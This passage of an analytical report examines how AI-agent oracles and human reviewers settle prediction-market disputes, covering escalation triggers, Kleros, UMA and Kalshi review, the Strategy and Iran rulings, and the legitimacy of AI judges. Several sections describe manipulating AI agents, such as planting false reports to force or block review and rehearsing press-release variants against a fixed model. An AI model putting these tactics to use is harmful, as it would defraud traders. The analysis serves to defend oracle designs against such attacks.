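We can use Kota's figures to calculate the maximum accuracy possible with each trigger. The majority vote made 203 errors, 114 of them unanimous. If only the 211 split votes go to people and every reviewer is right, those 211 correct answers join the 864 unanimous answers that were already correct, for a total of 1,075 out of 1,189, or 90.4%. Accuracy can't go higher with this trigger because reviewers never receive the 114 unanimous errors.

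A wider trigger also sends people the 415 unanimous answers with lower confidence.

| Queries sent to people | Reviews | Errors nobody reviews | Accuracy if reviewers are always right | Accuracy if reviewers are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 203 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 211 | 114 | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Split votes and less confident unanimous answers | 626 | 12 | 99.0% | 93.7% |
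| All, as in manual override | 1,189 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |

Reviewers who are right 90% of the time produce a worse result by reviewing everything than by reviewing only 626 queries. The AI is right on 97.9% of the other 563, so these reviewers would introduce more errors there than they removed. The last row assumes that the reviewers answer from scratch. The same pattern holds for the reviewer from the section on manual override, who corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. That reviewer reaches 89.0% by reviewing everything and 89.9% by reviewing only the 626, because on the remaining queries they would correct 6 answers and spoil about 17.

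Reviewers improve the result only if they are more accurate than the AI on the queries they receive. The AI was right on 57.8% of the split votes and 75.4% of the 415 unanimous answers in the wider group, which gives 69.5% for all 626 queries in that group. Reviewers who are right 72% of the time would thus raise overall accuracy to 84.2% by taking all 626 queries, and to 85.4% by taking only the split votes.

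Kota did not test people on these questions, and 90% may be optimistic. If reviewers did only as well as the people who broke ties in Berger and colleagues' datasets, they would get 61% of Kota's split votes right, barely more than the models' majority. Market reviewers should do better because they can look things up, which many of the participants in those datasets could not. A panel could also help. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would be right 90% of the time by majority vote.

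If each query takes 13 minutes, an oracle with 1,000 queries a day would need about 5 people to review the split votes, 14 or 15 for the wider trigger and 27 for a manual override. Escalated queries would probably take longer than average, but they also contain more errors. Reviewers would find one error in every 2.4 split votes, one in every 4.1 of the less confident unanimous answers, and one in every 47 of the remaining queries. In that last group, finding each error would take about ten hours.

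The 99.0% ceiling would probably be lower on new ones, because Kota fitted the confidence cut-off to these questions. The 90.4% ceiling for split votes does not depend on the cut-off.

### Finding the errors that agents share

The simplest way to find unanimous errors is to send a reviewer a fixed share of unanimous answers, chosen at random, whatever the agents' confidence. This corrects few answers. Checking 10% of Kota's 978 unanimous answers would take 98 reviews and find about 11 of the 114 errors. Escalating split votes alone can reach at most 90.4% accuracy, and adding these checks would raise that limit to 91.4%.

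The checks are more valuable as a measurement. Without them, an operator sees only the queries on which the agents disagreed and cannot tell whether unanimous answers are becoming less reliable. But small samples can mislead. If the operator checked 10% of the 563 answers with higher confidence, there would be a 28% chance of finding none of the 12 errors. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 300 and find no errors, which would take 65 hours at 13 minutes each.

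Random checks must also happen before finality to change a payout. The system should choose which queries to check only after the agents have voted, so that nobody can predict which answers will go unreviewed.

More varied agents would turn some unanimous errors into visible disagreements. If Kota's three models made their errors independently, the ceiling for escalating split votes would rise to 99.4%. But they would split on about 44% of questions instead of 18%, so people would have to review 527 queries instead of 211, which would take about as many reviewers as the confidence trigger does. Since mixing suppliers barely helped in Kohli's tests, separate searches may be a better source of variety.

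Sending every high-value query to people limits the largest losses without requiring the operator to predict which answers are wrong, but it delays payouts in the markets where most traders are waiting for their money. Traders could also stay below the review threshold by spreading a bet over several smaller markets on the same event, unless the operator adds up the amounts.

### How a party can manipulate the trigger

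A trader has a reason to make the agents disagree if they expect the agents to rule against them and the human reviewers to be more favorable, and a reason to prevent disagreement if they fear the reviewers' decision. A single false report can do either, depending on how the agents search.

Having agents search separately can make a false consensus very unlikely, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to force a review. Suppose a trader plants a report that has a 20% chance of fooling any one agent, and the system escalates unless all five agents agree. If the agents search separately, the report has a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of fooling all five and a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of fooling at least one. If they instead share one search and interpret the report in the same way, it fools either all of them or none, so the trader has a 20% chance of getting a unanimous wrong answer that no reviewer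 sees.

Designers can make it harder for a trader to force a review by accepting four matching votes out of five instead of requiring unanimity. The trader then has to fool at least two agents, which has a 26% chance of success. But a lone agent with the right answer no longer triggers a review either. A trader could also provoke disagreements on hundreds of small markets at once, so that the reviewers run out of time for the one that matters. Reviewing the largest markets first would weaken this attack.

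Supra expects misinformation campaigns, such as bots that distort social media sentiment. It proposes assigning agents to committees at random, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and detecting unusual inputs. Random assignment makes it harder to bribe agents in advance, but neither it nor proof of a page's origin helps if every agent reads the same false page. Requiring two sources with separate origins for each answer would make a false consensus harder to produce. Delaying payment would also give outsiders time to challenge the answer.

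### When reviewers are late or disagree

An escalated query still needs an answer if the reviewers miss their deadline. Paying out on the agents' majority answer would have been right for 57.8% of Kota's split votes. Paying every share 50 cents, as Polymarket does when neither outcome applies, gives holders of the losing shares a reason to delay the review. Passing the query to new reviewers avoids both problems but takes longer.

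An AI oracle could adopt the rules for late and divided reviewers used by Kleros, a court system that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018. People deposit tokens for a chance to serve as jurors, and the software draws a jury at random, with better odds for larger deposits. In an example from *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), three jurors have three days to vote. Jurors who miss the deadline lose part of their deposit and receive no fee, according to Kleros. Jurors may not withdraw from a case, but they can vote "refuse to arbitrate", for example if the contract served an illegal purpose.

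Three jurors always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, but on the trade agreement they could split evenly between signed, delayed and cancelled. Kleros normally recommends two options for this reason. The jurors could first decide whether the ministers signed by the deadline and, only if the answer is no, whether the agreement was delayed or cancelled.

Anyone can appeal a Kleros ruling. The number of jurors and the fees rise exponentially with each appeal. Nethermind explains that most cases therefore end after few or no appeals, while the possibility of much larger juries discourages bribery. Aragon's *Appeals* describes a similar system in which the first appeal goes to 9 jurors, the second to 27 and the third to 81. The appealing party must put up three times the jurors' fees, so at $20 per juror the three appeals would require $540, $1,620 and $4,860. Kleros lets other people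 contribute to either side's appeal fees and rewards those who backed the winner, so a party with a strong case but little money may still be able to appeal.

More jurors improve a decision only if they are more often right than wrong. If each juror has a 45% chance of being right and they vote independently, a jury of three is right 43% of the time and a jury of nine only 38%. Adding jurors could therefore make decisions worse when an appeal leaves a specialist court. A Kleros appeal moves to a more general court once the jury reaches a set size, and Kleros advises people who set up new courts to consider whether the jurors there will have the necessary skills.

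Human jurors may also use AI to decide cases. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* discusses a juror who lets an AI read the evidence and produce a ruling, and suggests that this may be acceptable if the AI is good enough. For an AI oracle, this practice would defeat the purpose of escalation, because a query on which several models disagreed would go to another model.

Appeals protect every round of a Kleros case except the last against bribery. Jurors lose tokens if they end up on the losing side. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) criticises the system for rewarding them for predicting the majority instead of deciding independently, but this incentive does make them wary of a bribe if a later jury is likely to overturn the result. In an early trial, one case went through all five allowed appeals. According to Kleros' *cryptoeconomic deep dive doges on trial*, the jurors in the sixth round knew that nobody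 could appeal their decision, so an attacker could offer a bribe that left them no worse off whichever side won. If an attacker gains control of the court by buying most of the deposited tokens, the one remaining defence is for the community to start a new version of the system without the attacker's tokens and let users choose between the two.

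## Who the human reviewers are and what they stand to gain

A reviewer with a large bet on a market can earn more from a wrong answer than from a right one. Kalshi bars members of the committee that decides its contested markets from voting on any in which they have an interest. UMA's token holders, who settle Polymarket's disputes, are anonymous, so UMA relies on financial penalties to keep them honest. A penalty works only if it exceeds what the voter expects to gain from a wrong ruling, and some voters hold bets in the markets they judge.

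### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | How chosen | How paid | How removed | Protection against judging their own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange staff and committee (Kalshi) | The company hires staff; a board committee appoints three committee members | Salary, for staff | Dismissal; committee members can lose their seats without cause | Committee members may not vote where they have an interest |
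| Token holders (UMA) | Anyone can buy tokens and deposit them | Tokens taken from the losing side | No removal, but minority voters lose tokens | Only the financial incentives |
| Jurors (Kleros) | Random draw, with better odds for larger deposits | A fee for each case | Loss of deposit for late or minority votes | The random draw |
| Approved proposers (Polymarket) | A record of accurate proposals | A reward for each accepted proposal | Monthly, if accuracy falls too low | The bond, and challenges from outsiders |
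| Appointed experts (American Arbitration Association) | The AI picks one from a roster | A fee | A party can object | Objections on grounds such as bias |

Kalshi's staff settle ordinary markets. Before paying out, Kalshi may start a review "at its sole discretion", and the review can involve its Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's rulebook of January 2025, the committee has three members. At least two must be Public Directors, who are board members independent of the company. Another committee, made up only of Public Directors, appoints the three members for a year at a time and may choose them from among its own members. Two members are a quorum if one is a Public Director, so two people can settle a market.

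The rulebook also forbids employees and committee members from trading on inside information. But it lets an affiliate, owned by the same holding company as the exchange, trade on Kalshi for profit, provided it keeps separate systems and doesn't see inside information. A ruling can therefore make money for a company with the same owner, even if no committee member has a bet.

Staff who have no bets on a market also make disputed decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column from early 2026, describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the Oscars. The *New York Times* published one figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure because its rules referred to the moment when a major news source published a number.

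Kalshi sometimes reverses its decisions. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reports that Kalshi admitted settling an American football market "in error" and paid the winners in full after a post about the mistake had gone viral. A trader who gets less publicity has few options, since DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* finds no independent appeal process.

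Kalshi expanded the committee's powers in March 2026, after a backlash over an Iran market whose outcome depended on a person's death. Its amended rules let the committee set a "fair settlement value" in such cases, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

Polymarket's US exchange similarly has its own Markets Team settle markets, while the international platform uses UMA, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent handbook.

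Kleros stops traders from choosing which cases they judge, though this is weaker protection than a ban on interested voters. Someone who holds 10% of the deposits in a court has about a 27% chance of getting at least one of three seats, and about a 3% chance of getting the two needed to decide the case. A UMA token holder, by contrast, can vote on every dispute, including any they have bet on.

An appointed expert who is paid the same whichever side wins has no direct reason to favour either, but may still want to please whoever can appoint them again. The American Arbitration Association's system probably reduces this temptation, because the parties do not choose the arbitrator.

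### Why token holders are supposed to vote honestly

UMA's voters deposit their tokens, and those who vote with the minority lose some of them to the majority. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the contestant that the other judges will pick. If voters cannot coordinate, the obvious guess is that the others will choose the correct answer. If an attacker buys tokens to force through a wrong answer, honest voters can win the attacker's tokens by outvoting the attacker. All token holders also have a reason to protect the oracle's reputation, because the tokens lose value if people stop trusting it.

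The theory can fail even when nobody has a bet. Let *V* be the value of a voter's tokens, *k* the difference between the majority's reward and the minority's penalty as a share of *V*, and *q* the chance that the wrong answer wins. Compared with voting for the right answer, voting for the wrong one gains the voter, on average,

(2*q* − 1)*kV*

This is positive whenever *q* is above one half. The voter's own opinion of the facts matters only if it helps to predict how others will vote. If a rumour, a large holder or a note from Polymarket convinces voters that the wrong answer will win, the penalty gives them a reason to vote for it.

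Now suppose the voter also holds shares that will pay *B* more if the wrong answer wins. Let δ be the chance that this voter's tokens decide the result, and *D* the fraction by which a wrong ruling lowers the token's price. A dishonest vote then pays if

(2*q* − 1)*kV* + δ(*B* − *DV*) > 0

A voter who has $100,000 in tokens, faces *k* = 0.2% and is almost sure that the right answer will win would expect to lose about $200 by voting dishonestly. If the voter's shares would gain $50,000 from the wrong answer, a wrong ruling would cut the token price by 5%, and the voter has a 1% chance of deciding the result, the second term is worth $450, which is more than the dishonest vote costs.

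The fall in price deters large holders more. Someone with $10 million in tokens would lose $500,000 from the same 5% fall, and would have to win more than that on a bet to come out ahead. Bets of this size are possible in the largest markets, such as the $345 million one on peace with Iran that Dina reported on. Every holder also shares the loss in token value, while only those who made the bet profit from it.

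### The minerals and Strategy votes

The clearest failure was a vote in March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries had seemed to agree in February, but UMA's voters ruled that this was not a full agreement, and the deal then fell through. Holders of "Yes" shares tried again in March, while Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, arguing that the February agreement had counted after all.

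With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended "No". Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but they no longer had time to change their votes. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to "Yes", and "Yes" won with 99%. By this account, it switched to keep up its record of being on the winning side. The 99% is weak evidence of how many voters thought there was a deal, because once "Yes" looked certain to win, voting "No" meant losing tokens.

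Astral Codex Ten calls this the only case it knows of in which the oracle "genuinely broke down". It describes the other famous disputes, including the one over Zelenskyy's suit, as honest disagreements about ambiguous rules that were handled about as well as possible. PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA* reports that Polymarket now issues clarifications earlier, before or during a dispute, and that this has reduced the need for refunds and later corrections.

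In June 2026, one of these clarifications became central to a dispute. Traders were betting on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as "No", and UMA's token holders then settled on "No" with 98.6% of the voting power.

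In a note to voters on 1 June, Polymarket argued that neither Strategy, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale before the deadline, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) quotes the note. Companion markets with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already settled "Yes", which is consistent with Polymarket's reading because the disclosure came before both deadlines.

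Critics replied that the market was about when the company sold, not when it disclosed the sale. Galaxy Research, quoted by The Block, argued that Polymarket had changed the rule after people had traded, so that it depended on confirmation of the event rather than the event itself. One trader said he lost $500,000, partly because the market stayed open on 1 June and he bought more "Yes" shares. He did not blame UMA's voters because he thought they had to apply the rules as Polymarket had rewritten them.

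This trader is probably right about where the decision was made. A voter who thought the note broke Polymarket's own rule against changing a question's intent would still have expected most others to follow the note, and would have lost tokens by voting "Yes". But the 98.6% is equally consistent with voters agreeing with Polymarket. In either case, Polymarket's staff, who have no vote, had more influence than any voter.

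The Defiant also quotes analyst Eric Conner, who accuses large token holders of exploiting vague rules to save their own bets. That may happen in some disputes, but the near-unanimous Strategy vote isn't evidence of it, because the note alone could explain that result.

### How concentrated the votes are

Better evidence of conflicts comes from a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data in May 2026, which *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one in five disputes at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

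In August 2025, UMA counted 420 different voters in recent votes. If the number was similar in 2026, about 2% of the voters could decide most disputes by voting together. One person can control several wallets, so the number of people may be even smaller.

These figures do not show how many rulings were wrong. A link to a Polymarket account is not a conflict if the voter has no position in the disputed market, and a conflicted voter with few tokens may have had no effect. But the figures include only traceable links, so they would omit a voter who bets from an unconnected wallet or through a friend.

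UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as "Scout", who admitted to regularly voting on markets where he held positions. He defended the practice to the *Journal* by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since traders with money on a market read its rules and follow the news. But Kalshi pays people to do that work and can forbid them to trade on what they learn.

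Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had gone into dispute in 2026, about eight a day and more than in all of 2025. If each dispute took two hours, three full-time employees could have kept up, so the number of disputes alone does not explain why Polymarket leaves them to token holders.

### Approved proposers

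UMA's voters see only a small share of markets. The dispute rate was about 1.3% in August 2025, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), so proposers decide most outcomes. Until then, anybody could propose an answer to a Polymarket question. UMA complained that beginners often proposed wrong answers, sometimes encouraged by people who wanted to dispute the proposal and collect part of the bond.

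That month, UMA's token holders approved a new contract proposed in *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025). It lets Polymarket decide who may propose answers and adjust the bond and challenge period for each market. Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, must both consent to any upgrade. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and UMA's token holders still vote on disputes.

UMA's first whitelist of Polymarket proposers had 37 addresses. Most qualified by making at least 20 proposals in three months with more than 95% accuracy, but The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the list also included employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* notes that the addresses are anonymous. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a proposer is also betting.

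Over the previous three months, the listed proposers had made 96% of all proposals and been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The other 4% of proposals therefore contained about two-thirds of the errors. If the listed proposers had made those proposals too, with their usual accuracy, total errors would have fallen by about 65%.

The measured effect was close to this. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement, compared with August. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the kinds of markets could explain some of the fall. Disputes reached record numbers the following year, although Polymarket had also grown.

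UMA soon relaxed the entry test so that proposers could respond faster, and by November the list had 177 addresses. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, a proposer now needs only five proposals in six months with more than 95% accuracy, so someone with exactly five must get them all right. A proposer who is right 85.8% of the time has a 46% chance of getting five out of five, but would have had only about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 under the original test. UMA repeats the check every month and removes proposers who fall below the threshold. Risk Labs can also change the list at its discretion.

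Critics saw the list as a step towards centralisation. PolymarketGuide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* argues that Risk Labs and Polymarket answered rising disputes with restrictions when they could have taught more people to take part. For an AI oracle, such a list could admit bots on the same terms as people, since admission depends only on their record.

### What Protocol V2 changes

Polymarket's Protocol V2, the rebuilt system it was testing in October 2026, still sends disputes to UMA's token holders. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the contract that connects the new markets to UMA. The two-dispute path is unchanged, and Polymarket's current documentation still describes it. Polymarket uses a Chainlink price feed, with no human vote, only for markets on whether a price will go up or down.

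The new contract gives more power to insiders. UMA's team opens each request and chooses the bond and the challenge period, within limits. A trusted party must also settle the request before the result counts, and the contract sets no deadline for this. The auditors assumed that everyone with these powers acts honestly.

The audit also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market directly, as a remedy if a change of settings leaves the market stuck on UMA's side. If Polymarket could also do this after a vote, it could manually override the token holders. The Defiant reported in June that Polymarket had no such power.

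### How a conflicted reviewer affects each mode

Under manual override, a reviewer with a conflict of interest can change any answer, even one on which all the AI agents agree. But changes to unanimous answers are easy to spot and, as Kota's data showed, rarely needed if the agents are confident. An operator could have a second person check every such change, which would take little time if the first reviewer is honest and competent.

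Another weakness of Supra's version is that a DAO or its token holders choose the reviewers. If votes there were as concentrated as they are in UMA, a few large holders could appoint a reviewer who favours them, without having to win a vote on each market.

In a mixed quorum, a person with a conflict of interest needs other members' votes to pass a wrong answer. In the committee of five agents and four people described earlier, an answer needs six votes, so a trader who bribes all four people still needs the votes of two agents. The agents protect the vote only as long as they are right. UMA's vote lacks this protection because only token holders vote.

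Under escalation, a reviewer with a conflict of interest sees far fewer queries. But when Kota's models disagreed, the majority was right only slightly more than half the time. A reviewer who rules against the majority will therefore often be correct, which makes a bribed ruling hard to tell from an honest one. Both sides can usually find some support in the rules, as the Strategy traders did. These markets may also be the most profitable to corrupt, because traders who disagree about the rules can keep betting against each other even after the event.

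Escalation therefore needs strict conflict-of-interest rules even though few cases reach reviewers. The operator could draw reviewers at random after the agents disagree, so that a trader does not know in advance whom to bribe. It could also exclude anyone with a position in the market, but this works only if it knows who the reviewers are, because an anonymous token holder can place the bet from another wallet.

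## Whether human review makes an oracle's answer legitimate

Reviewers with no bets can still give an answer that half the traders reject. Whether the losing traders should accept it depends on what they agreed to beforehand, whether anyone listened to them, and how often such reviewers are right. Human review can improve some of these and worsen others.

Calling a decision legitimate can mean that people accept it, which a survey can measure, or that they have good reason to accept it, which takes an argument to establish. Both senses differ from accuracy, since a bribed reviewer may happen to pick the right answer and an honest, careful one may still pick the wrong one. A trader who never learns of the bribe will probably accept the result despite having good reason not to.

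Continued use does not prove acceptance either. In a survey of 1,919 job seekers in the United States, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). Heavy trading on Polymarket is therefore weak evidence that traders accept the way it settles disputes.

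### Four grounds for accepting a loss

Prior consent to a known procedure is one ground for legitimacy. A trader who knew how the market would settle, and could have stayed away, has less to complain about than one who learned the rules afterwards. Consent counts for less when people have no real choice, as when a farmer's only available insurer uses an AI oracle to decide drought claims. It also covers only the procedure people knew about. Critics of the Strategy ruling complained that Polymarket had changed the procedure after they had bet.

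The second ground is an impartial judge, who gains nothing from either answer and treats similar cases alike.

The third is a hearing with reasons, so that losers can present their side and learn why they lost. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1990 in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had a say, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. They also cite a 1996 review that found fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. An oracle has to satisfy those people, since winners seldom object.

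Good results are the fourth ground. They concern the track record of the procedure, so one wrong answer need not destroy its standing.

The grounds for legitimacy can conflict. A reviewer who listens to new arguments gives the losers a better hearing but makes the ruling harder to predict, so traders know less about what they are consenting to.

### The Iran peace deal and Zelenskyy's suit

Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the rules of the Iran market, under which an agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Under the same rules, an "explicitly temporary" agreement, such as an extension of April's two-week ceasefire, did not count.

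The memorandum the two governments announced in mid-June fits both descriptions. According to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, it declares "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also commits them to reach a final agreement within 60 days.

The date was also in doubt for the contract with a 15 June deadline, which drew $177 million in trading. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that President Trump called the deal "complete" the day before the deadline, and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed the memorandum. But Trump did not sign it until 17 June, when he told reporters that if he did not like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

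UMA's token holders settled the market as "Yes". While voting was still open, more than 99% of the voting power was behind that answer. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the market, calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and that all seven voted "Yes". He also linked at least three wallets used to bet on "Yes" to votes for "Yes".

The seven could have decided the vote alone, but they probably did not need to. If 99% of all votes were for "Yes", then about 98% of everyone else's votes were too. This near-unanimity is hard to interpret because UMA takes tokens from voters who end up in the minority. A group of losing traders has threatened to sue, and one of them told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that the group had sent Polymarket dozens of emails without a reply.

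The market "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", which opened on 22 May 2025, had simpler facts but was just as hard to settle. After he appeared in a jacket and shirt at the NATO summit, a community-run Polymarket account posted that he had worn a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. The BBC and the *New York Post* also said he had worn a suit, according to *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z crypto.

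Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that UMA's voters chose "No Suit Yet" in the disputes of 25 and 30 June and "No Suit" in the dispute of 4 July, with 93–94% of the vote each time. The market settled as "No" on 8 July after $242 million in trading. In the final stage, "Yes" shares never traded above 20 cents. That price shows that traders expected UMA's voters to rule "No", which they could have expected even if they thought the outfit was a suit.

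The Iran ruling can be reconciled with the Strategy ruling earlier that month. In both, the answer matched what the parties had announced by the deadline. The two governments had announced their deal, and Strategy had not yet disclosed its bitcoin sale. Judging by announcements may be a sensible principle, and losing traders might accept it if somebody explained it. But a token vote produces only a tally, so they have to guess whether the voters applied it.

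### The argument for review, premise by premise

The usual case for having people review such questions can be set out in four steps:

1. Some queries need a value judgement.
2. People answerable to those affected should make such judgements.
3. Human review supplies such people.
4. Human review therefore makes the answers to those queries more legitimate.

The first premise is true of fewer queries than it may seem. Deciding whether a company behaved unethically clearly requires a value judgement. Deciding whether a peace is "permanent" requires a narrower choice about how to read a contract, because somebody has to decide whether the wording of the memorandum counts or the chance that the peace will last. No further fact about Iran settles this, and two people with the same moral views could choose differently. The suit market needed a decision about where a category ends. Still, both markets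 satisfy a weaker premise that is enough for the argument, namely that some queries have more than one defensible answer and that choosing between them moves money from one group to another.

More precise rules would leave less to decide, but they can also produce unfair results. In an example from a16z crypto, a market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the federal personnel agency's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency updated its website on 13 November, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A person with some discretion could have ruled for them, but only by departing from the rule everybody had read.

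The second premise is more plausible if "answerable" means that reviewers must explain their decisions to the losers and can be removed for misconduct. It cannot mean that reviewers must do what the affected people want, because the two sides of a bet want opposite things. If traders could vote a reviewer out, the reviewer would have a reason to favour whichever side had more traders. Courts protect judges from the parties for this reason. A model can produce an explanation, and although punishing it would achieve nothing, the company that runs it can bear consequences. The more plausible reading therefore does not rule out an AI judge with a responsible company behind it.

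Supra compares its committees of AI agents to "a decentralized jury system". The comparison fits how the agents argue towards a joint answer. But a jury has authority partly because its jurors are members of the community who may one day be defendants themselves. The agents lack this source of authority, however well they argue.

The third premise is the weakest. UMA's voters are anonymous, may have bets in the market they judge, and owe the losers no explanation. Kalshi's directors can remove members of its review committee, but traders have no say. The American Arbitration Association's arbitrator comes closest to satisfying the premise, because the parties know who the arbitrator is and can object to them, and the arbitrator signs the award and gives brief reasons. Even so, the parties get no human judgement if the arbitrator approves the draft without scrutiny.

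The conclusion therefore holds only when identifiable, impartial people examine the question and explain their answer, and only for queries with more than one defensible answer. For a query about a football score, a reviewer can add legitimacy only by making the answer more accurate.

### An AI judge fixed before betting starts

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote the a16z crypto article, proposes letting a language model settle markets without human review. The creator of a market specifies its rules, the exact version of the model, the model's instructions and the sources it may use. The blockchain records a cryptographic commitment to all of this so that nobody can change it later. When the market ends, the model runs with those instructions, and its answer determines who gets paid. Hall's publisher is part of a firm that invests in blockchain companies, and Hall advises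 blockchain projects and start-ups, so both may profit if such markets grow.

This judge may do better than any human reviewer on the first two grounds of legitimacy. Every trader can inspect the whole procedure before betting and decline to bet if they dislike it. The judge is the same for everyone, holds no bets and cannot be bribed. Nobody can reinterpret the rules halfway through.

Before betting on Iran, traders could have tested the AI judge by showing it a sample memorandum with a permanent ceasefire and 60 days of further talks, and asking whether it would count. They had no comparable way to find out how 565 token holders would vote.

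Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," because traders can allow for its mistakes if they know which model will judge.

But predictability also helps cheats. Anyone who can run the model in private can try hundreds of versions of a press release or a planted news story until one produces the answer they want. They cannot rehearse this way with a human reviewer. Hall recommends several independent sources. This makes planted stories more expensive, but it does not help when the person drafting the official document has bet on the outcome.

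Even if the model is fixed, its answer may vary. In Wen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o often changed its answer when asked again about the same market. Supra warns that the output of AI agents often varies between runs. A market's rules could specify in advance that the majority answer from, say, 15 runs will be used. This would make the result more repeatable, though on a close question like "permanent" the answer could still depend on chance.

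When traders allow for a model's quirks, prices reflect a mixture of the event's probability and their guesses about the model. Hall complains of the same problem in another context, that of bad settlement systems, where prices partly reflect traders' guesses about the judge. This already happens with human judges. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, points out that the Iran contracts stayed open for trading during the dispute, so people could bet on how the arbitrators would rule.

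Someone also has to choose the model and write the question. A market creator who has studied how the model reads "permanent" can choose wording that favors their own bet. Hall wants platforms to develop tested standard combinations of models and instructions, which would limit this kind of manipulation. Conflicts of interest would then matter mostly when people set the standards, and less in each ruling. Critics would have longer to examine a standard than a single ruling, but a biased standard would affect every market that used it.

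Hall says that people will still have to decide what to do when the model is obviously wrong. If they can reverse a payout, the system has a manual override, and traders never consented to the model alone. If they can only choose a better model for future markets, the contract pays the wrong side even though everybody can see the mistake. Hall prefers general rules to case-by-case judgement, which suggests the second option, but a trader who has lost $500,000 because the model misread a date is unlikely to find that legitimate.

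His proposal also leaves out a hearing, one of the four grounds. He asks for resistance to manipulation, reasonable accuracy, openness in advance and neutrality. A designer could let both sides submit arguments for the model to read, but each submission would be another opportunity to manipulate it.

### What makes a decision seem fair

Experiments can show which of these features people care about and whether they accept a procedure, but not whether they should accept it. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people to rate ways of making public decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants thought it fairest when an official used an algorithm's prediction as one piece of information, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. Ratings fell in between, at about the same level, for an official who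 had no algorithm and for one who mostly adopted the algorithm's assessment.

In this last finding, people rated an official who mostly defers to the machine as just as fair as one who does all the work. An oracle's operator might therefore win acceptance with a reviewer who checks very little, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on surveys to judge human review.

People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a 2021 experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black members. Traders who suspect UMA's largest token holders of voting for their own bets may prefer an AI model for similar reasons.

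Giving reasons may matter more than having a person decide. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed official letters on matters such as a refused daycare place to 4,250 people in Germany. Some letters had a human signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in how well they explained the decision.

When decisions came without reasons, participants rated the automated ones 0.58 points less fair than the human ones on a seven-point scale. Saying only that the office had followed "applicable regulations" did not narrow the gap. Giving a specific reason, such as that none of the chosen daycare centres had a place, narrowed it to about 0.2 points. Specific reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by 1.2 points, about twice the effect of a human signature. Automated decisions with specific reasons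 therefore scored about 0.6 points higher than human decisions without reasons.

If this carries over to oracles, a losing trader would rather get an AI's explanation of why the memorandum counted as permanent than an unexplained vote by token holders. But the reasons in the letters were simple and presumably true, whereas a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

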